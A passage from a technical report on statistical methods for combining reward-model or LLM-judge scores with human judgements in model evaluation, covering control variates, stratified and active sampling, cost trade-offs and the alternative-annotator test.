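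Further training can break the assumption too. When A learned to write even longer answers in the earlier example, its reported win rate rose to 73.75%, although people still preferred it on only 55% of prompts. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 0.3375/0.45, or 75%, which is even further from the truth. Human judgements of A's latest responses would avoid this error, and a developer who has them can use a control variate instead.

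### Limiting the error rates to a plausible range

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by keeping each of the evaluator's two error rates within a range based on the human sample. Like maximum likelihood, their method estimates these rates together with the win rate or failure rate.

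Each range is a 75% credible interval, meaning the true rate has a 75% probability of lying inside it, given the labels and a starting assumption that all rates are equally likely. In the running example's sample of 600, the ranges would be roughly 83% to 87% for sensitivity and 53% to 60% for specificity. The true specificity, 60%, is at the edge of its range. More labels would narrow the ranges.

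The limits reduce variance but can add bias. A range so narrow that it excludes the true rate biases the estimate, while a range that is too wide has little effect. Shen and colleagues analyse this trade-off for the simpler case in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. If those values are slightly wrong, the bias remains however much data the developer collects, while the advantage in variance shrinks as the sample grows. Fixing the values can therefore make the estimate more accurate with a small sample but less accurate with a large one. When failures are rare, the estimate is most sensitive to a mistake about how often the evaluator flags good responses.

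In experiments with prompted judges, the version with ranges had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than PPI++ and similar methods. One test estimated how often a classifier mislabelled toxic comments, and another estimated how often a language model gave unsafe responses. When the method grouped responses by the judge's confidence and allowed a different error rate for each group, its estimates had up to about 30% less error than the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

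The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover ranges estimated from the same labels used to estimate the failure rate. Both tests also involved yes-or-no failures, not preferences between two responses. For a win rate, a control variate is safer because its lack of bias depends on how the developer draws the sample, not on assumptions about the reward model's errors.

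## How many human judgements can reward-model scores save?

Reward-model scores can reduce the number of human judgements an evaluation needs, but seldom by more than half. Zhou and colleagues measured savings of 6% to 25% on real votes. The saving depends on how closely the scores match human choices, which is limited because people disagree with one another.

### From correlation to savings

If a developer scores far more outputs than people judge, the control variate multiplies the number of human judgements needed for a given precision by 1 − ρ². The table applies this rule to the 620 judgements that human evaluation alone needs to estimate model A's win rate with a standard error of two points.

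| Correlation (ρ) | Agreement with people | Saving (ρ²) | Judgements needed instead of 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% | 564 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 465 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 49% | 316 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 118 |

The agreement column assumes that the two models are evenly matched and that the evaluator makes equal numbers of errors in each direction, so ρ = 2 × agreement − 1. Because the saving depends on the squared correlation, a moderately accurate evaluator saves little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, used as a prompted judge, matched 68% of human preferences in about 55,000 Arena comparisons. Under the same assumptions, its correlation would be about 0.37 and its saving about 13%.

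The reward model in the running example has a correlation of 0.47 with human choices, so it saves 22% of the judgements and the developer needs about 480 instead of 620. Before the cost of scoring, this saves about $70 at $0.50 per judgement, or about $1,500 at $11, the upper estimate for a lawyer's pairwise choice.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply the same rule to statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. The developer needs about 780 human judgements without the scores, or about 610 with them, for an 80% chance of detecting A's five-point lead over an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Planning such a study requires only rough values for the win rate and the reward model's sensitivity and specificity, which a small pilot can supply.

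### When the pool of scores is small

If there are few scored outputs, the reward model's average over them is itself uncertain, and the saving shrinks. With n human judgements and N further outputs that have only scores, the variance falls by

ρ² × N / (n + N).

The table shows how many judgements the running example needs for a standard error of two points.

| Further outputs scored | Judgements needed | Saving |
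|---|---|---|
| 0 | 619 | 0% |
| 500 | 554 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 530 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 511 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 489 | 21% |
| Unlimited | 483 | 22% |

A few thousand extra scores give most of the benefit. If people already judge every prompt in a small benchmark, the scores can't save any human judgements until the developer finds new prompts and generates responses to them.

### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the saving for yes-or-no scores. In the notation used earlier, b is the model's true score, and p and q are the evaluator's agreement with people when the model succeeds and when it fails. The theorem states that

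if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

When an evaluator is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, no matter how many outputs the evaluator scores.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased method can do better than the control variate. The three numbers b, p and q completely describe how the human and automatic scores relate. The Cramér–Rao bound gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate of such numbers can have. For b, this bound equals the variance of the control variate with the best α, so the saving cannot exceed ρ².

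They then look for the largest ρ² that the condition allows. For a given score and agreement rate, ρ² is largest when q is 0 or 1. If the evaluator misjudges every failure (q = 0), ρ² is at most 1/9. If it catches every failure (q = 1), ρ² reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/(2b) when the evaluator's agreement rate equals the model's score.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator with 90% agreement rejects all ten wrong answers. Its ten errors must then be rejections of correct answers, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, the highest value possible with these two percentages. It approaches 0.5 only as the model's score approaches 100%.

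High agreement does not guarantee even a small saving. An evaluator that ignored the answers and passed a random 90% of them would agree with the truth 82% of the time in this example and have no bias on average, but it would save no labels. The average of p and q, written m, is more informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)(2m − 1)² and |2m − 1|, which gives a saving between 20% and 45% for the running example. The actual saving of 22% is close to the lower limit, as were most of the values in their experiments.

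The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, that the model under test stays fixed, and that the developer has to learn the evaluator's error rates from that sample. It does not cover methods that use a prompt's text to predict where the evaluator will be wrong.

### What "no more accurate" means for preferences

The theorem compares similar quantities when a question has a right answer, because the model's score and the evaluator's agreement both depend on knowing that answer. For preferences, b is instead the model's win rate, which depends on its opponent and does not measure how well the model could judge responses.

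The theorem does not apply to the running example, because the reward model agrees with people on 74% of prompts and model A wins only 55%. A more general version covers evaluators that make fewer errors than the model has losses. If the evaluator's error rate is at least ε times the model's loss rate, with ε between 0 and 1, the developer still needs at least a fraction ε/2 of the labels. Here ε is 0.58 (26% divided by 45%), so the bound permits a saving of up to 71%, far more than the actual 22%. The factor-two limit would apply if A beat a weaker opponent on 80% of prompts and the reward model's agreement stayed at 74%.

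Reward models also give more than a yes or no. The gap between two rewards can be turned into a probability that people prefer A, and then recalibrated so that people really do prefer A on 70% of the prompts given a probability of 70%. Let c be the average probability that these recalibrated scores assign to the choice people actually made. Dorner and colleagues show that for such scores

ρ² = 1 − (1 − c) / (2b(1 − b)).

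If c is no greater than b, ρ² is again at most 0.5. This result is weaker because it applies only to the control variate and its equivalents, such as PPI++, so some other unbiased method might do better with continuous scores.

The same formula shows how much human disagreement limits the saving. The best possible score for each prompt would be the exact share of people who prefer A. For that score, c equals the rate at which two randomly chosen people agree. If the models are evenly matched, the largest possible saving is therefore

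2 × agreement between people − 1.

Even a perfect reward model could save only 45% of single human judgements at the 72.6% agreement between people that Ouyang and colleagues reported, and 62% at the 81% agreement on MT-bench. In a close comparison, disagreement between people can keep the saving below half even when the factor-two theorem does not apply.

### How much did strong judges save?

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in human judgements on several benchmarks, with language models rather than reward models as judges. On MMLU, they graded one model against another model's answers. The saving was below half, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Even a judge somewhat stronger than the model under test did not save more than half.

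On MT-bench, GPT-4 chose between responses from six models, and the majority vote of human experts was treated as the correct answer. The saving in human judgements was close to half for some models but never reached it. This test is closer to reward-model evaluation because it involves preferences, but it excluded ties and used only the first of each question's two turns.

When the researchers used continuous scores, taken from the probabilities that Llama-3.1 405B assigned to each MMLU answer, the saving rose for every model they tested. It was still below half for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and slightly above half for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. These models date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger judge today could save more on the same models, but the theorem would still apply when it graded a model at least as accurate as itself.

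### Giving the evaluator more information

The limit applies only when the evaluator is no better at judging than the model is at the task. Running a program's tests, looking up a source or reading a reference answer can make judging easier than answering. Recent evidence on reference answers is encouraging, but it concerns accuracy, not the number of human labels saved.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gave 11 prompted judges a reference answer on five groups of tests. Average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the judges could also agree by repeating mistakes in the shared reference. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and 82.3% with a vote based on five, so extra references added little. With evenly matched models and balanced errors, that gain in accuracy would raise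 the saving in human judgements from about 39% to 42%.

A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise be wrong, but judges may not follow it in those cases. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that prompted judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The test covered only question answering, and some of the replacement answers were implausible.

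Other kinds of extra information can make a judge worse. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), prompted judges assessed 120 labelled episodes from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Adding the policy document to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, lowered its score on one set of labels from about 0.74 to 0.58. The judge became stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. A developer should therefore test any added material against human labels before relying on it.

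### Tuning on fresh labels

A developer can also use some of the human labels to train the evaluator and the rest for the correction. The two sets should be separate, because an evaluator makes unusually small errors on the examples it was trained on. The developer can instead split the labels into several groups and use each group for both purposes in turn.

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, work out how to divide the labels. They trained a small network on top of a language model's representation of wine reviews to predict the critics' ratings. With s training labels, the variance of its errors was close to

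11.06 × s^(−0.318) + 2.17.

Dividing this by the number of labels left for the correction gives the variance of the final estimate. With 10,000 labels, the formula gave a recommended training share of 10.3%. The best share in the experiment was 10%, and anything from 5% to 20% worked about as well.

Ye and colleagues also trained the network to minimise the variance of its errors instead of their average square, because the correction removes any constant error. This reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%, depending on the number of labels. The full method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings.

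Those savings may not carry over to preferences between language models' responses, because a response does not reveal how a reader will vote in the way that a wine review reveals much of the critic's opinion. The closest evidence on preferences is a 2025 study in which Zhou and colleagues roughly tripled a Skywork reward model's saving on Arena by tuning it on existing votes. Such votes are also a more practical source of training data for a small evaluation, since setting aside a tenth of 620 judgements would provide only 62.

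### Accepting a small bias

The factor-two limit does not apply to a developer who knows the evaluator's error rates. If those rates were known exactly, an unlimited number of scores would determine the win rate without any new human labels. With a limited number of scores, Shen and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is the human-only variance divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ². In the running example, 620 judgements and 9,380 further scores would give the same precision as about 2,700 judgements alone, with a standard error just under one point.

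Even a small error in the assumed rates can remove that advantage. If the developer assumes a specificity of 57% when the true figure is 60%, the estimated win rate is about 2.3 points too low on average. Its typical error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 points for the human judgements alone. To beat the control variate, the assumed specificity has to be within about two points of the truth. Measuring specificity with a standard error of two points would take about 600 prompts on which people prefer B, or roughly 1,300 judgements in all, which is more than twice as many as the evaluation itself uses.

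Reusing rates from earlier evaluations would be cheaper, but those rates may not fit a new model. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by using plausible ranges instead of fixed values. Their 2026 tests showed gains over PPI++ but provide no direct evidence about preferences.

### Estimating the difference directly

When people rate two models' responses separately, a developer can collect fewer ratings by using the same prompts for both models. A difficult prompt tends to lower both ratings, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared effect.

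In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured the benefit of pairing, or using the same sentences for each system, on six machine-translation datasets. Using different sentences would have raised the variance of the human-only comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. With automatic scores added, the increase was 11% to 167%. Much of the benefit of pairing is therefore available without an automatic evaluator.

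Scores can then reduce the remaining variance. The saving is again ρ², but ρ is now the correlation between the difference in the two models' human ratings and the difference in their automatic scores on the same prompt. Chen, Guo and Li point out that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the one for either model alone. An evaluator that recognises difficult prompts but cannot tell which response is better might correlate highly with each model's human ratings and still save no human judgements in the comparison.

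A pairwise choice compares two responses to the same prompt, so the win rate in the running example already has this advantage. Pairing matters more when people compare each of two models with the same baseline, or when they give ratings. Dorner and colleagues show that the best weights for estimating the gap between two such models can differ from the best weights for estimating each model's score. But choosing new weights for every pair can produce contradictory rankings, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

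## Which outputs should people judge when the budget is fixed?

The safest way to use a fixed number of human judgements is to sort the outputs by their automatic scores, divide them into five to ten groups, and have people judge a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. This captures most of the benefit of using the scores. Having people judge more of the outputs that the automatic evaluator scores with low confidence can reduce the estimate's error further, but it can also make the error much larger, because automatic evaluators often give wrong scores with high confidence.

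### Sampling in proportion to group size

A simple random sample can be unlucky. In the running example, the reward model picks A on 64.75% of all prompts, but on 67% of the 600 that people happened to judge. A control variate corrects for this imbalance afterwards, while stratified sampling prevents it. The developer uses the scores to divide the prompts into groups, or strata, decides in advance how many prompts people will judge in each group, and draws that many at random. The estimate is

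sum over groups of (group's share of all prompts × average human judgement in the group).

With proportional quotas, a group with 10% of the prompts gets 10% of the judgements. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, because only human judgements enter the averages. If the scores contain no information, the groups are effectively random and the developer gains nothing.

The simplest grouping in the running example has two strata. People prefer A on 72.2% of the 6,475 prompts where the reward model picks A, and on 23.4% of the other 3,525. Of 600 judgements, about 389 go to the first group and 211 to the second. The variance of the estimate now depends only on how much people's answers vary within each group:

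variance = (0.6475 × 0.722 × 0.278 + 0.3525 × 0.234 × 0.766) / 600.

This gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 without the scores. The control variate achieved the same 22% saving. Both methods remove the variation between the two groups and leave the variation within them, so using both would add nothing here.

With a reward model, the developer can sort prompts by the gap between A's reward and B's. Only the order of the gaps matters, so the arbitrary scale of rewards, which made the original PPI so inaccurate on raw scores, does not affect the sorting.

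Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combined the two methods by giving each group its own control-variate weight. They prove that in large samples, stratifying with proportional quotas gives an average at least as precise as that from PPI++. They tested the method with ten groups on three human-labelled datasets, one of galaxy images and two of text from language models. On Seahorse, where people judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, 300 human ratings combined with automatic scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone. On AttributedQA, where people judged whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document, the confidence intervals were up to about 30% narrower than with human labels alone, compared with about 20% for PPI++. In both text tests, the automatic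 scores came from language models fine-tuned for these checks, not from reward models trained on preferences. The best results also relied on quotas that were not proportional.

### More judgements where people's answers vary

If people would give the same answer to every output in a group, one judgement is enough to learn the group's average. Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey statistics, therefore sends more judgements to groups where people's answers vary more:

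group's quota = total judgements × (share × standard deviation) / (sum of share × standard deviation over all groups).

Suppose there are two groups of prompts of equal size, and people prefer A on 50% of the prompts in the first and 95% in the second. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22, so dividing 200 judgements in proportion to them gives the first group 139 and the second 61. The variance of the overall estimate is then about 13% lower than if each group got 100.

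The rule barely helps in the running example. The standard deviations in the two groups are 0.45 and 0.42, so the first group's quota rises only from 389 to 396 and the variance falls by less than 0.1%. This will often happen with preference data, because the standard deviation changes slowly around an even split. It is 0.50 when people prefer A half the time and 0.46 when they prefer A 70% of the time. Unequal quotas help most when we can use the scores to identify outputs on which nearly everyone gives the same answer.

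The standard deviations are unknown until people have judged the outputs, but a developer can estimate them from a small pilot or from the evaluator's probabilities. If the evaluator gives every answer in a group a 95% chance of being acceptable, the implied standard deviation is 0.22. That estimate is correct only if people accept about 95% of those answers.

### Sampling where the evaluator seems unsure

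Active sampling applies the same idea to individual outputs. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each output its own probability π of going to a person, which is higher when the evaluator's score appears less certain. For yes-or-no judgements, it measures uncertainty as twice the probability of the less likely answer, so a score of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1 and a score of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.1.

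A plain average of the human judgements would be biased, because the sample contains too many outputs that the evaluator found difficult. The remedy is to divide each correction by the probability of making it:

estimate = average over all outputs of [s + (h − s) × j/π].

Here s is the automatic score, h is the human judgement, and j is 1 if a person judged the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluator gives 0.9 to an answer that people reject, so the right correction is −0.9. If π is 0.1, a person judges the answer one time in ten, and the correction is then divided by π to give −9. Its average over all possible samples is 0.1 × (−9) = −0.9. This works for any π above zero, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the evaluator's confidence is misplaced.

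The price of misplaced confidence is variance. In a set of 1,000 outputs, a correction of −9 lowers the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. If the evaluator had been so confident that π was 0.01, the same human judgement would have lowered it by 9 points. For N outputs,

variance = [Var(h) + average of (h − s)² × (1/π − 1)] / N.

The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the evaluator's error on that kind of output, and it becomes very large when π is tiny but the error is not.

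Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing the selection probabilities with a uniform probability. If people judge 10% of the outputs and the two are weighted equally, every output has at least a 5% chance of selection. They report needing over 80% fewer labels in their best case, but that is compared with a method that used no predictions, and their data came from opinion surveys, the census and protein research.

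Active sampling can also do worse than random sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) used a model trained on little data to predict whether survey respondents approved of a presidential candidate. Choosing respondents by the model's uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than choosing them at random. The paper's robust method uses labelled examples to decide how far to move towards uniform sampling, and allows for mistakes in the estimated errors. In large samples it is at least as precise as both uniform and purely active sampling, provided the developer can estimate the best mixture of the two accurately.

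### What share of outputs should people see?

These methods assume the number of human judgements is fixed. If scores also cost money, the developer has to divide the budget between scoring and human judgement. Sending a smaller share of outputs to people frees money to score more outputs, but leaves fewer human judgements for correcting the scores.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed share:

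share = √[(price of a score / price of a human judgement) × MSE / (Var(h) − MSE)].

Here MSE is the average squared difference between an output's score and its human judgement. The formula applies when the MSE is below Var(h) × human price / (human price + score price). Otherwise people should judge every output.

To use it in the running example, the developer first calibrates the scores, replacing each of the reward model's choices with the probability that people prefer A. That probability is 0.722 when the reward model picks A and 0.234 when it picks B. The variance of the human judgements is 0.2475 and the MSE is 0.193. If a score costs a hundredth of a human judgement, the best share is

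√(0.01 × 0.193 / 0.054) ≈ 0.19.

The table shows what a standard error of two points then costs, counting the price of one human judgement as 1.

| Price of a score | Share people judge | Outputs scored | Human judgements | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores used | 100% | 0 | 619 | 619 | 0% |
| 1/100 | 19% | 2,700 | 508 | 535 | 13% |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 8,200 | 491 | 499 | 19% |

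Even free scores would save only 22%, so there is little point in looking for a much cheaper evaluator once a score costs a thousandth of a judgement. A more accurate one would help more. For calibrated scores with a correlation of ρ with human judgements and a relative price of c, the total cost as a fraction of human evaluation alone is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(cρ²))².

If c is a hundredth, scores lower the total cost only when their correlation with human judgements exceeds about 0.2.

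This calculation requires calibrated reward-model scores. If the developer used the reward model's raw choices, scored as 1 or 0, the MSE would equal the 26.25% disagreement rate. That exceeds the variance of the human judgements, so under the formula people would judge every output, and the developer would discard a useful reward model. The formula also assumes that prompts and responses are free and unlimited, but a developer with a benchmark of 1,000 prompts can't score 8,200.

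Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best active rule for choosing outputs. People judge every output on which the evaluator's expected error exceeds a threshold, and they judge each remaining output with probability proportional to that error. The rule adds almost nothing in the running example, because the reward model's calibrated scores are about equally unreliable whichever model it picks.

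### Savings in practice

Angelopoulos and colleagues report their largest savings from an experiment in which both raters were language models, not people. They estimated how often a preview version of GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on 1,073 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. The expensive "strong rater" was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a prompted judge that compared each pair ten times, five in each order. They treated its majority verdict as the truth. The cheap "weak rater" was Gemma-3 4B, a small language model they had fine-tuned to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of models.

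Active sampling reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget that Gemini alone would have needed. The saving would probably be smaller with people as the strong rater, because Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that people's verdicts are harder to predict than a language model's.

Choosing individually which outputs people should judge was only slightly better than sending people a fixed share at random. The advantage was clearer when the researchers kept only the pairs in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty, which left a wide gap between easy and hard cases.

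The tests on AttributedQA and Seahorse did use human labels. The researchers had no earlier data for setting the sampling rates, so they estimated them from the first 200 labelled outputs. Both designs then gave more precise estimates than human judgement alone for the same spending, though the gains on Seahorse were small because the automatic evaluator was weak. On AttributedQA, active sampling again did little better than sampling a fixed share. A hypothetical version given the evaluator's true error on every output often did much better, which suggests that poor estimates of uncertainty limited active sampling's performance.

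An initial 200 judgements is also a lot for a small evaluation. They still count towards the final estimate, but they would use about a third of a 620-judgement budget before the developer could apply the chosen design.

### Sorting by score captures most of the benefit

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared all these designs on the same data. They used human preferences from AlpacaFarm (648 pairs of responses), Chatbot Arena (2,870 pairs) and HelpSteer3 (2,017 pairs), and human labels from AttributedQA for 19 question-answering systems that had each answered the same 1,000 questions. They scored the preference pairs in both orders with two prompted judges, based on Mistral and Qwen models, and scored the question-answering systems with a model that checks whether evidence supports an answer. They did not test a reward model.

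People had already labelled every output, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those for the outputs a design selected, and compare the resulting estimate with the average over the full set. They repeated this thousands of times for each design. In the main tests, the budget covered labels for a quarter of the outputs.

Dividing the outputs into ten groups by score and sampling from each group in proportion to its size lowered the mean squared error by 7% to 38% in the eight preference tests and by 32% to 66% for the question-answering systems. The baseline was random sampling within any categories the dataset already had, such as coding or general questions. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in the scores and not from the grouping.

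After stratification by score, a correction such as PPI++ could reduce the error only slightly more. Even with the best possible weights, which the researchers calculated from the hidden labels, a linear correction lowered the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Developers have to estimate those weights from the labels they buy. When the researchers did this separately in each group, the correction increased the error by 3% to 9% in the preference tests, because each group had too few labels to estimate a weight reliably. Without score groups, the same kind of correction lowered the error by 5% to 38%. Stratification and correction therefore provide mostly the same benefit, as they do in the running example.

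### When confident scores mislead

Liu and colleagues then kept the ten groups but set the quotas by Neyman's rule, using the evaluators' probabilities to estimate how much people's answers would vary. Compared with proportional quotas, this reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the preference tests, the error fell by 3% and 7% on HelpSteer3, while changes on the other two datasets ranged from a 0.4% reduction to a 3.9% increase.

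The system with the largest improvement had five low-scoring groups in which people had given every answer the same label. The evaluator's confidence in those groups was justified, so moving labels to other groups had no downside.

Post + rerank, the system with the largest increase, shows the effect of an overconfident evaluator. In its highest-scoring group, the evaluator scored almost every answer near 1, implying that people would accept nearly all of them, but people had accepted only 77%. The rule cut the group's quota from 25 labels to five, although the standard deviation of the human labels was 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. With 100 answers in the group, this cut multiplied the group's contribution to the variance by more than six. The other 20 labels went to groups where they reduced the variance much less.

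The researchers tested this explanation by changing how extreme the evaluators' probabilities were. Making them more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20. Less extreme probabilities also bring the quotas closer to proportional ones, so the improvement does not come only from better calibration.

In the preference tests, even the best possible quotas, set with full knowledge of the human labels, lowered the error by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, and by 8% and 11% on HelpSteer3. For the question-answering systems, they lowered it by 8% to 69%. Unequal quotas are therefore unlikely to help much in a typical comparison of two models, but they may be worth testing on yes-or-no checks where the labels within some groups are almost unanimous.

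### Do pilots and active sampling do better?

A pilot can reveal where the evaluator is overconfident, but it uses up part of the budget. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the labels on a pilot and used the results to set quotas for the rest. For all 19 question-answering systems, these quotas did worse than quotas based only on the scores, because the pilot gave just a few labels per group. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave a lower error than score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median improvement of 7%, but for only one of the eight preference tests.

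How well active sampling performed depended on the method it was compared with. The robust method of Li and colleagues had a lower error than uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score groups for only four. The earlier method of Zrnic and Candès, with a hard limit on the number of labels, beat proportional sampling for seven. In the preference tests, the robust method always had a higher error than stratified sampling, by 6% to 32%. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues used a version that did not adjust the weight on the scores.

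The robust method can also exceed the budget, because it controls only the expected number of labels. On the question-answering systems, about 48% of runs used more than the planned 250. A team that can't pay for extra judgements would have to change the method and test it again.

### Better scores can give a worse ranking

With 250 labels per system, score-based quotas gave more accurate estimates than proportional quotas for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems. But the best system was correctly identified in only 97.21% of runs with score-based quotas, compared with 99.07% with proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, score-based quotas led to the wrong system being ranked best 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas.

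One reason is that the estimate for the best system, which had 71.4% of its answers supported, became less accurate. It was one of six systems whose error increased, and its mean squared error rose by about half. Better estimates of weak systems do little to help a developer find the best one.

The other reason is that a ranking depends on differences between systems. For systems A and B,

variance of the difference = variance of A's estimate + variance of B's estimate − 2 × their covariance.

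When people judge two systems on the same questions, the two estimates share some error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The covariance between the estimates measures this shared error. Setting quotas separately for each system changes which questions the systems share. Across all pairs of systems, the fall in covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the variance of the differences. For the winner and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from less accurate estimates of the individual systems.

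The mixture of learned and score-based quotas did better. It found the best system in 99.40% of runs and put the fewest pairs in the wrong order, but it was slightly worse than proportional quotas at identifying the top three. The best design may therefore depend on whether a developer wants to choose one model, draw up a shortlist or publish a full ranking.

### Why some intervals were too narrow

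A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the same mixture of quotas, the usual intervals contained it in only 88.09% to 93.54% of samples, depending on the system. Intervals for quotas based only on the scores contained the true value in 93.75% to 95.08% of samples.

Some of the shortfall comes from bias, because the pilot results affect how much weight those same results get. Suppose all the pilot answers in a group happen to be acceptable. A rule that assigns more labels to groups with more variation will then assign few to that group, so the pilot results will largely determine its average. If the pilot answers had been mixed, the group would have received more labels and the pilot results would have counted for less. Overestimates and underestimates from the pilot therefore don't cancel out. When the pilot alone set the remaining quotas,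 the bias reached 1.83 percentage points.

The intervals can also be too narrow because a few labels give an unreliable measure of variation. In the Post + rerank group that received only five labels, people would accept all five answers about a quarter of the time. The group would then seem to have no variation and add nothing to the interval's width, even though people reject 23% of its answers.

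Liu and colleagues separated the two effects for quotas that relied entirely on the pilot. With these quotas, the intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of samples. Using the correct variance raised this to between 87% and 95%, and also removing the bias brought it to about 95% for every system. Neither correction is possible in a real evaluation, because both require the full set of human labels.

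Skipping the pilot solves the first problem but not always the second. With 100 labels and quotas based only on the scores, the intervals for Post + rerank contained the true value in 85.5% of samples.

### A simple starting procedure

For a developer who has scores but no relevant human labels from earlier evaluations, Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within score groups:

1. Score every output. To compare two models with a reward model, use the gap between the two rewards for each prompt.
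2. Sort the outputs by score within any natural categories, such as coding and general questions, and divide each category into five to ten groups.
3. Set each group's quota in proportion to its size before anyone judges an output, then draw the outputs at random within the group.
4. Average the human judgements in each group and weight each average by the group's share of all outputs.

Fewer groups work better when the budget is small. HelpSteer3 has four categories, so ten groups per category makes 40 groups. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of those groups got only two labels each. Using five groups per category gave a lower error with both judges.

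A developer who has a fully labelled dataset from a similar evaluation can use it to test designs for choosing outputs before paying for new judgements. The developer hides the old labels and runs each design many times at the planned budget, counting any pilot labels toward that budget. The test should measure the result the developer needs, such as how often the design picks the better model or how often its intervals contain the true win rate.

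## When can a reward model's verdict stand in for a person's?

A reward model can replace a human evaluator on a task if its verdicts match the other evaluators' about as well as another person's would. If they don't, a developer can accept its most confident verdicts and send the remaining pairs of responses to people. Both approaches limit how often the reward model is wrong, but its remaining errors may favour one language model, so its average score can be very inaccurate.

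### Comparing the evaluator with one more person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether an automatic evaluator can take over a task. Their alt-test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. A fixed pass mark for agreement with the majority would be arbitrary, because people also differ from the majority, more often on some tasks than on others. The alt-test uses the people themselves as the standard:

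1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer as the evaluator, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out. (For ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings.)
2. Count the items on which the evaluator matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the items on which the person did at least as well as the evaluator. Ties count for both.
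3. Test whether the evaluator's share of items is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the evaluator's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The evaluator passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose the evaluator and one annotator match the other annotators equally well on 70 of 100 items, the evaluator does better on 14 and the annotator does better on 16. The shares of items on which each does at least as well as the other are then 84% for the evaluator and 86% for the annotator, and the difference has a standard error of about 5.5 points. An ε of 0.2 lowers the threshold for the evaluator to 66%. It exceeds that by 18 points, more than three standard errors,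 so it wins. With an ε of 0.1 the threshold is 76%, and the evaluator loses because its eight-point margin is not significant.

The test's result therefore depends heavily on ε. When the researchers varied ε for four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values are also most lenient where human evaluation is most expensive, which is often where mistakes are most harmful. A developer testing medical advice might reasonably choose a smaller value.

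### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six prompted models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two could not process images, so only four did the two image tasks. The table shows the results for prompts that contained no examples.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
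| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled workers | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled workers | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled workers | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
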